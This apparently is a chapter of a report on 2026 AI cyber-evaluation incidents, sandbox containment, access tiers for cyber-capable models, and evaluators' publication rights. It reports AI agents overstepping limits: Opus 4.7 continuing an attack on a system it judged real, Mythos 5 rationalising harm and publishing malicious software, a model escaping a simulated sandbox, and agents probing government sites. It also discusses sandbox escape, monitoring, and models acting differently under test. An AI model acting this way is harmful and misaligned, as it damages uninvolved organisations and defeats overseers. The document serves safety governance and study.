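In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so a model could reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, and its own evidence only partly supports it. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest model behaved best, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

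Anthropic was less comfortable a month later, when *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named faults in the models as well as in security. The models had engaged in motivated reasoning and had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September Anthropic added that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. Both the environment and the model had failed, so a tester who fixes only the environment will still have a model with the same faults.

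### Pauses and resumptions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause, and external ones had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training was running again by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand.

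AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then announced at the start of October that it could resume most of its evaluation work. By December it was publishing results from its hardest simulated network yet, where it again tested models with their safeguards off.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that a pause should last long enough to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. Axios saw no assurance that the companies would take that long. In late September the Associated Press reported a further pause, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government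 websites. AISI's December results include a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so outside testing had continued, but the results do not show when OpenAI restarted its own training.

### What testers changed

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

1. Run the test in a hardened sandbox without internet access, with a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before each evaluation.
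2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution.
4. State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end the run if it leaves the agreed scope.

Under the fourth practice, testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the sandbox, the claim that the model has no access is false and misleads it, but the instruction still applies.

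The second practice is better at finding holes in a sandbox than at proving that there are none. By the 3/n rule, a model that has failed to escape 300 times could still succeed up to 1% of the time, and at that rate 141,006 runs would include about 1,400 escapes. Testers would need about 423,000 failed attempts to bring the expected number below one. This estimate overstates the danger because most ordinary runs are not escape attempts, but a sandbox that has passed such a test still needs the live monitor.

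AISI made similar changes. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, which used to be standard in cyber tests, and they check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. AISI admits that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. Irregular fixed the faulty scenario and described further work to document and recheck its environments. The SC Media column proposes that customers also get a contractual right to learn, months later, whether their own tests ran in a configuration that turned out to be faulty. That right seems well worth having, given that Anthropic's earliest cases went unnoticed from April to July.

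Three American agencies published guidance in mid-October on preparing for such incidents. The TechRadar column criticises it for addressing the companies doing the testing and offering little to the organisations their agents hit. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It recommends using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly and rehearsing the emergency shutdown, and it cautions against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone.

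### Realism against isolation

AISI left internet access on because a human attacker can download tools and look things up. A model without that access may fail at something it could do in the real world, so strict isolation can make a dangerous model look safe. But every real connection also gives the model a way to reach people who never agreed to take part in the study.

Isolation also costs money. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the model evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. One leading AI company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws. That would be cheap and realistic, but it would also involve the software's owners in the experiment.

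Testers can replace much of what the internet provides by storing copies of common tools and documentation in the sandbox and having other models play the people an agent might try to deceive. Anthropic took this approach furthest in a study of a model it had deliberately trained on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. A second model simulated the result of every action the trained model took. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not go nearly as far. However, a model may recognise a simulation and behave differently in it.

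A more lifelike simulation reduces that problem, but it also gives a model fewer signs that it has strayed onto a real network. Anthropic's models had this difficulty.

AISI's latest network shows how much a simulated test can establish. It imitates a company with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network lacked security staff, real users, cloud services, old and forgotten equipment, and one important Windows protection that AISI had switched off for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Such errors were therefore still occurring after the summer's reforms, though this one was inside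 the simulated network.

Some of these gaps made the task easier than a real attack, and others may have made it harder. A British official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* thought the network might be more secure than many real ones, but would not take the result as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. Researchers can still learn that these models are dangerous without connecting them to the internet.

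This suggests that testers should begin in isolation. If the model succeeds there, a connected test adds little to the decision. If it fails, testers should make the sandbox more realistic before anyone calls the model safe because of that failure. A real connection is justified only when the remaining doubt could change the decision, and then only to listed destinations, with a monitor that can cut the connection. CSIS goes further and says that safe tests should not reproduce sensitive real systems perfectly, and that testers should disclose the tests' limitations instead.

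### The comparison with biological laboratories

Biologists have graded containment for decades. The American manual, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, has four biosafety levels, each adding precautions to the one below. Level 1 is an ordinary lab bench for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 restricts entry and uses protective cabinets for work that could create splashes or droplets. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and air flows into the lab to keep them from escaping. Level 4 is for germs such as Ebola, and staff wear air-supplied suits or handle the germs inside sealed cabinets. The level depends on both the germ and the procedure.

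AI testers could borrow much from this. A model without tools needs less containment than one that runs code, and an agent with its safeguards off needs more than either. Fixed levels would also let a developer ask a contractor to meet a known standard, which might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular before the first run.

The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory usually picks its biosafety level from what is already known about a germ, while an evaluator runs the test to find out how dangerous the model is. It is therefore sensible to assume that a new model is more capable than the last one and to relax the controls later. Biologists who alter a virus face a similar uncertainty, which is why the H5N1 teams worked in laboratories with more than the standard level 3 protections.

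An AI agent can also search for weaknesses in its containment, whereas a virus escapes through accidents such as a torn glove or a faulty filter. A filter that stopped a virus last year will stop it this year if somebody maintains it, but an agent's successor will probably be better at finding the weak point. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, doubts that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring can solve this problem, because it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builder.

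Strict containment rarely spoils the result in biology, because sealing a virus in a cabinet doesn't change the virus, but cutting a hacking agent off from a network prevents the tester from measuring some of what it can do. This creates a conflict for the most capable models, which need both the strictest isolation and the most realistic tests. The sandbox must also have at least one connection to the outside, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers and only its actions take place inside the sandbox.

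AI is easier to contain than a virus in one respect, because AISI could end all its runs within an hour, while nobody can switch off a virus that has escaped the laboratory. But stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. The harmful software that Mythos 5 published was available for only about an hour, yet 15 systems ran it.

Laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs in the United States also answer to federal inspectors. AI test environments mostly have voluntary guidance, although Australia plans to go further. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, a government review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government announced a regulator, compulsory security controls throughout development and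 rapid reporting of incidents. The government had not yet published a draft law or a starting date.

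## Who may be admitted

Even when a model is well contained, its developer must decide who may work with it. Developers have begun to write down their admission rules, which combine up to six criteria: competence, independence, the security of the applicant's own systems, a legitimate purpose, legal accountability, and nationality or security clearance. How much each criterion counts depends on whether the access is for a decision, an audit or defence.

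### Anthropic's requirements for evaluators

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what an outside evaluator of frontier models needs. Evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They also need independence, so they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The other two requirements, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), are sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Only expertise and independence help in choosing evaluators, because the developer has to provide the other two.

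Six employees of METR are so far the only evaluators at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and reviews only the chemical and biological part of a risk report.

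### What each criterion protects against

Competence matters because an unskilled reviewer can declare a dangerous model safe. Developers can check for it, as Anthropic does in its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security workers a less restricted model. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a firm hired to attack its customers' systems can present a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. An in-house team can present professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report. These checks may miss self-taught people and newcomers. They also don't screen out malicious applicants, since a skilled criminal can hold the same certificates and could do more with the model than an unskilled one.

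The independence criterion exists because a reviewer with a stake in the result may bias the verdict. The usual check is a declaration of shareholdings, clients and funding. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it makes significant use of free access to the companies' models. On a strict reading of Anthropic's rule, that is a mild operational dependence. The criterion's larger drawback is that it excludes many of the people who know a frontier model best, because they helped build it and own shares in the company.

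Developers also ask about the security of the applicant's own systems, because a thief who can't break into the developer may try the reviewer instead. For the middle tier of its programme, Anthropic wants organisations to attest that they use phishing-resistant logins, replace access keys at least every seven days, control their devices and outgoing connections, and run background checks. An attestation is only the applicant's word, and even a sincere applicant can be wrong, as Irregular was about its test environment. This criterion is the hardest for volunteers and small laboratories to meet, but it is also the easiest for the developer to help with, by lending an outsider a secure computer and a desk, as Anthropic did for METR.

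To check purpose, a developer asks what the applicant will do and who has authorised it. Anthropic's in-house applicants for the middle tier must confirm that somebody with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Applicants can lie convincingly, so the check is of little use without monitoring afterwards. Anthropic therefore retains participants' data by default, although it exempts some organisations. Researchers doing exploratory work do badly under this criterion because they cannot yet say what they are looking for.

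Legal accountability gives the developer somebody to sue, report or ban. Individuals who apply to Anthropic show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registered name, address and number. These checks exclude researchers who work under a pseudonym, as some in computer security do. They also protect the developer less than they seem to, because a contract has little force if no court will enforce it against the signer.

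Nationality and security clearance requirements are meant to protect against espionage. A clearance is a government's judgement, after a background investigation, that it can trust someone with secrets. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does not name nationality as a ground for refusal. It says that the company considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody will divert the capability or compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The risk of compulsion is a better criterion than nationality, because a foreign expert may have no ties to her government and a citizen may be careless or in debt. But it is much harder to check, and a reviewer in a hurry will probably fall back on the country of residence.

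### Admission rules in practice

In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access, the lowest being the ordinary public model. By the end of November, OpenAI offered trusted access in two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and an older verification scheme into three tiers in October, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In the table, a dash means the published rules set no number.

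| Scheme | Who can get in | Numbers | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber (May) | Vetted defenders, for work in authorised environments | – | Fewer refusals on defensive work, such as analysing malicious software |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber (May) | Defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger verification | – | Authorised attack exercises and penetration tests |
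| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments, after review | – | Fewer refusals on some models; the newest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals cannot apply | – | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with a verified identity and security work to describe | No default limit | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
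| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations with evidence of authorised offensive work and stricter security | Up to 75 users each | Penetration tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids; reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 users each | The fewest blocks on cyber work |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (April) | Organisations that secure critical software | 11 launch partners and more than 40 others | Use of the model on their own systems |
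| Anthropic, top evaluator level | METR staff | 6 people | Access close to an employee's |

These cyber tiers mostly loosen a model's restrictions rather than increase its skill. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. Anthropic tested its own tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage hacking challenges five times each. The safeguards blocked all 50 attempts for ordinary users, while 4 attempts succeeded with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

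Wrongly admitting somebody to Red Team Access is therefore a much bigger mistake than wrongly admitting them to Defense Access. That justifies heavier paperwork and longer waits for Red Team applicants. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applicants in two days and Red Team applicants in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. The test was Anthropic's own and used only ten challenges. It also measured attacks, so it provides little evidence of how useful Defense Access is to the people it is meant for.

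Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for the tiers meant for offensive work, or lets an approved organisation simply pass its access on to customers. OpenAI also says that no purchase or contract guarantees admission. At both companies, approval covers only one field. Anthropic's biology safeguards remain on in every cyber tier, and OpenAI has a separate trusted access scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its biology model.

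### How the risk of a leak grows

If each admitted person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking what they know in a given year, the chance that at least one of n people leaks that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People admitted | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% |
| 25 | 2.5% |
| 75 | 7% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

The 0.1% figure is invented. Six is the size of the METR team, and 25 and 75 are the user limits per organisation in Anthropic's two upper tiers. To keep a group of 2,000 as safe as a group of six, the developer would have to find people whose individual risk is 0.0003% (three in a million), which no background check can establish.

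It is a strong assumption that people leak independently. Colleagues share an office, a server and an employer, so one break-in can expose them all. If the 2,000 people worked in 20 organisations of 100, and in each organisation either everybody leaked or nobody did, the chance of a leak would drop from 86% to 2%. An average of two people a year leak in both cases, so the ties between colleagues make leaks rarer but larger. Real organisations are somewhere between the two cases.

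For a single secret, only the first leak matters. The seventh person to learn it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, but the 2,001st adds only about 0.014, because someone else has probably already leaked it. It makes sense either to keep such a secret among a handful of people or to plan for it to become public. Access to a model's capability is different because every misused login can do new harm.

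Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and something would go unreviewed. In this model, doubling the team to twelve would raise the risk of a leak from 0.6% to 1.2%. That is a small increase for twice the staff, so the fear of leaks is a poor reason to keep an audit team at six.

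### Four hard cases

A leading virologist from a country that is not an ally may be the best judge of whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work. She is competent and has a good purpose, but fails a nationality test. Such a test can exclude valuable expertise. A rule that admitted only Americans would have excluded Fouchier from the H5N1 work. The virologist doesn't need a login to a helpful-only model. She could help design the marking scheme, then grade selected answers in a reading room without seeing the model's internals. If the answers stay within her speciality, she will learn little from them, so a government that compelled her to talk would gain little too.

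A former employee who still owns shares in the developer may know where its tests are weak, but Anthropic's rule against equity rightly excludes him as an evaluator. If he holds $1 million in shares and an alarming report would cut their value by 10%, writing that report would cost him $100,000. Selling the shares would remove that problem, though he might still end up judging decisions he took part in. The evaluators can interview him as a witness without giving him a say in the verdict. His shares hardly matter if he wants to use the model to fix software.

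A cleared official without AI expertise can be trusted with secrets, but when a model scores poorly on a test, she can't tell whether the model is weak or the test is. She may still have to decide what the government does about the model. For that she needs the finding, the evidence behind it, and a technical adviser who has the same clearance and doesn't work for the developer. Giving her a login to the model would add a risk without helping her decide.

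A rival developer's test team is probably the most competent applicant, and its computers are likely to be secure. But it has a commercial reason to be harsh, or to be lenient if the two companies take turns testing each other. Deep access would also show it trade secrets it could use immediately. A reasonable compromise is access through an interface with some safeguards turned off, and Anthropic and OpenAI tried something like this with each other's models in 2025. The rival's motives matter less when it reports attacks that others can repeat. It shouldn't be the only auditor, though, because others can't as easily check a report that it found nothing.

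### Developers choose their own reviewers

The developer currently makes all of these judgements. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that experts worry about the independence of evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI select themselves. Funding adds to the worry, because Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself has said pooled or government funding would be better. Critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* compare the developers' arrangements to conflicts of interest in accounting and want the state to regulate instead.

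A developer that picks its own evaluator can favour a group whose methods it finds comfortable. METR takes no money from Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but these protections apply only after the company has picked the evaluator. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of the examiners who work inside large banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The important difference is that a regulator, rather than the bank, chooses those examiners.

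Reuters also reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder to carry secrets to a rival, but it would leave a small evaluation firm with a single client, the financial dependence that Anthropic's own requirements rule out. A waiting period for the individuals involved, or METR's practice of walling off the team, would protect the secrets with less risk to independence.

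*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery et al., 2024) criticised developers' access decisions as ad hoc and opaque. It proposed that each company publish a policy that assesses the risks of different kinds of users and commits the company in advance to conditions for granting and withdrawing access. Anthropic's tier rules now do part of this for cyber work. A published policy would let a rejected applicant show that the company had broken its own rules, but somebody outside the company would have to hear the complaint. For audits, a public body could assign an evaluator from a list of qualified ones, and the developer could object to a named person for stated reasons. The list would be short at present, which is a reason to train more evaluators as well as to take the choice away from the developer.

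### Large firms and allied states

Another objection is that these rules give the best tools to organisations that are already strong. A large bank has certified testers, an audited security programme and staff to fill in the forms, while a small hospital may have none of these. At the top tier, the US government helps review every new organisation that Anthropic considers, so it has a say in which foreign power companies and banks can test their systems with the least restricted models. Organisations in countries outside US alliances will probably wait longest, although attackers can reach them just as easily.

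Developers have expanded eligibility since April. Individual researchers and volunteer maintainers can now apply for Defense Access. A small testing firm without accreditation can reach the middle tier with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws. Anthropic also accepts applications for managed services, in which an approved firm's staff use the model on a customer's systems and hand over only finished work. The customer, such as a hospital, does not have to qualify.

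These replies answer the complaint about size better than the one about geography. Credits and managed services help organisations that lack staff, but not those refused because of their government. The best hope for those organisations is that admitted firms fix software they also use, or that an open-weight model catches up within the four to seven months estimated earlier. Concentrating access is easier to defend for the top tier, where a mistake could black out a city, than for work such as analysing malicious software. A developer that wants to be fair should therefore apply political criteria only to the top tier. Anthropic's rules come close to this, but its list of reasons for refusal also covers the lower tiers.

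### Researchers outside every scheme

Much safety research comes from people who have not been admitted to any programme. They test public models, often by trying to make them misbehave, which a developer's terms of service may forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that the risk of a lawsuit or a suspended account deters good-faith researchers. It also argued that admission programmes alone are not enough, because a company can favour applicants it expects to be friendly.

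They proposed two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it also promises not to close the researcher's account for such work. Since the developer can't always tell a researcher from an attacker, universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or the developer could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

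Attackers may claim to be researchers. A safe harbour that depends on conduct limits this risk, because the logs show whether somebody reported a flaw or used it. But the safe harbour is a developer's promise, so it doesn't bind a prosecutor or a third party whose system the researcher damaged. It also doesn't give anyone access to a helpful-only model, so it can't replace admission to a sealed review.

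An admitted reviewer may have a contract that protects good-faith work, while an outsider who finds the same flaw in the public product may have no protection. Anthropic's programme narrows this gap for individuals who qualify, but the company can withdraw their access at its sole discretion, and a rejected applicant's only recourse is to reapply to the same company after seven days. Letting a university or another outside body hear appeals would place little burden on a developer. It would also encourage people to report dangerous behaviour in public models, where no admission rule keeps attackers out.

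## What reviewers may publish, and how outsiders can judge it

A reviewer with access to a dangerous model can learn a great deal about it, but the public learns only what the reviewer may say afterwards. A completely secret review helps the developer fix what the reviewer found, but everyone else still has to take the developer's word. An audit is supposed to tell outsiders whether a company's claim is true, so its terms of publication limit its value to them.

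Suppose a developer can block publication of reviews. If reviewers complete ten reviews and the developer blocks the two critical ones, readers see eight reports, all favourable. If only three were favourable and the developer blocked the other seven, readers would see three reports, again all favourable. In both cases, readers learn little more than that some reviewers were satisfied. Knowing that ten reviews began would help, because readers could then ask about the missing ones.

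*Approval to publish* means that the reviewer can publish nothing without the developer's consent. *Redaction in predefined categories* lets the developer remove only the kinds of information that both sides listed beforehand. A reviewer with a *right to comment on redactions* may tell readers that something is missing and whether the removal was justified, without revealing what was removed. A *company attestation* is a developer's formal statement that something is true, given in place of the underlying evidence.

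Developers have good reasons to remove some details from published reviews. A report on a weak safeguard can help an attacker, and attackers also target reviewers. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### How the terms came about

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. One proposal was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work.

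Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

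The two people are anonymous, but Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal between technology companies, but in a safety audit the confidential information may be the evidence for the risk. A company that decides what counts as confidential then has something close to a veto over publication.

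More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

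Good terms don't remove all the pressure on a reviewer who hopes to be invited back, and a developer can influence a report without having a veto. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but made three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They then changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

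### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators also differ in what they may publish. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. METR's team in the top tier has similar publication rights.

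OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI's researchers analyse and debug training runs.

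Apollo has published the fullest account of its terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details about access. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people; no end date announced | Six people for four months |
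| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Four agreed claims, for specified models and periods |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague in the same field | Only authorised staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names |
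| Publishing what staff said | No special condition announced | Only with a company attestation or independent proof |
| Veto | None | Apollo publishes its own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but never just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may describe them and say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them |

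Both reviewers can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion and tell readers that something is missing. They differ more in how they can reach a conclusion and how much of the evidence they can show. METR's staff can follow up a worrying document about a model nobody had mentioned. Apollo has to stay within its four claims, which are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. These are good claims to test, but OpenAI agreed to them in advance, and an agreement drawn up before July would probably not have named the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

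Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team saw alarming reasoning in a model and changed the training data without recording why. Apollo can publish this if it finds proof elsewhere, for instance by comparing the data before and after the change. Otherwise, the attestation clause requires Apollo to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

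This rule is defensible because an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company accountable for what it says. OpenAI's lawyers will probably read every attestation closely, since California sued the company over safety in November. But the rule is most harmful where nobody left a written record, which is often the case for decisions about training. OpenAI also chooses whom Apollo may talk to, so it may leave out people whose accounts would be awkward for the company. Apollo's best protection is its right to report a refusal. A reader might overlook one refused attestation, but OpenAI would find it hard to explain away several in the same report.

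On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four credible partners and the work is valuable, but that the agreements do not keep the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. This looks to him like a retreat. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, and says Goodfire's part resembles contract work.

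OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans longer embedded engagements. Apollo, which accepted the terms, calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure. That may prove right, but Altman promised access like an employee's, and an employee is not confined to agreed claims and approved colleagues, so the critics are right about the pledge. Their case is weaker on publication, where Apollo's rights are much better than those of Anthropic's lowest tier.

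### What the reviews found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence of what this kind of access produces. In a risk report, a developer argues that its models pose an acceptably low risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of acting in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the draft with and without redactions, so it could judge what Anthropic proposed to remove. For example, Anthropic told METR how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown from one model to the next. The argument relied on the new models being similar to the old ones, and readers had no other way to check that.

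The next review covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but said more analysis would help in some places. METR had read five passages left out of the public version and had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February report and a March version, so readers can compare its verdicts before and after Anthropic's changes.

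The sharpest disagreement came in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure its limits, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it met that threshold.

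METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with this survey. Five employees had first chosen an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never given a direct answer, so the correct count was 15 of 16. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even 16 "Unlikely" answers could not have shown that the risk was very low. Employees were also told at the start of the survey that the company would use it to help rule the capability in or out, which may have influenced their answers.

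METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, with critical meaning that it disagrees with the main conclusion. It found significant problems in Anthropic's report but no critical ones (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in the report alone. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a field.

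Nobody outside the company could have corrected the count of 16, because the public report gave no hint that an answer was missing. Anthropic agreed to revise the text, and METR then published its original review alongside an updated one without that criticism. METR recommends reading the original. Anthropic made no redactions, although it could still have vetoed the whole review then. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none appeared. Permission to announce a review is an easy protection to grant, and reviewers who cannot get a veto removed should at least ask for it.

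METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. It began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review does not cover. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report came out on 20 October and 5 November, so the delay hasn't shrunk much.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies could not block publication, but they could have non-public information removed or made anonymous, and they could withdraw without a public announcement. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions.

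That statement is useful because it covers every redaction without revealing any of them. Letting companies withdraw silently is a worse arrangement, because readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left when it saw the draft. When findings are anonymized, a reader who learns that one of four developers has a serious problem can't tell which one to avoid, and the other three also come under suspicion.

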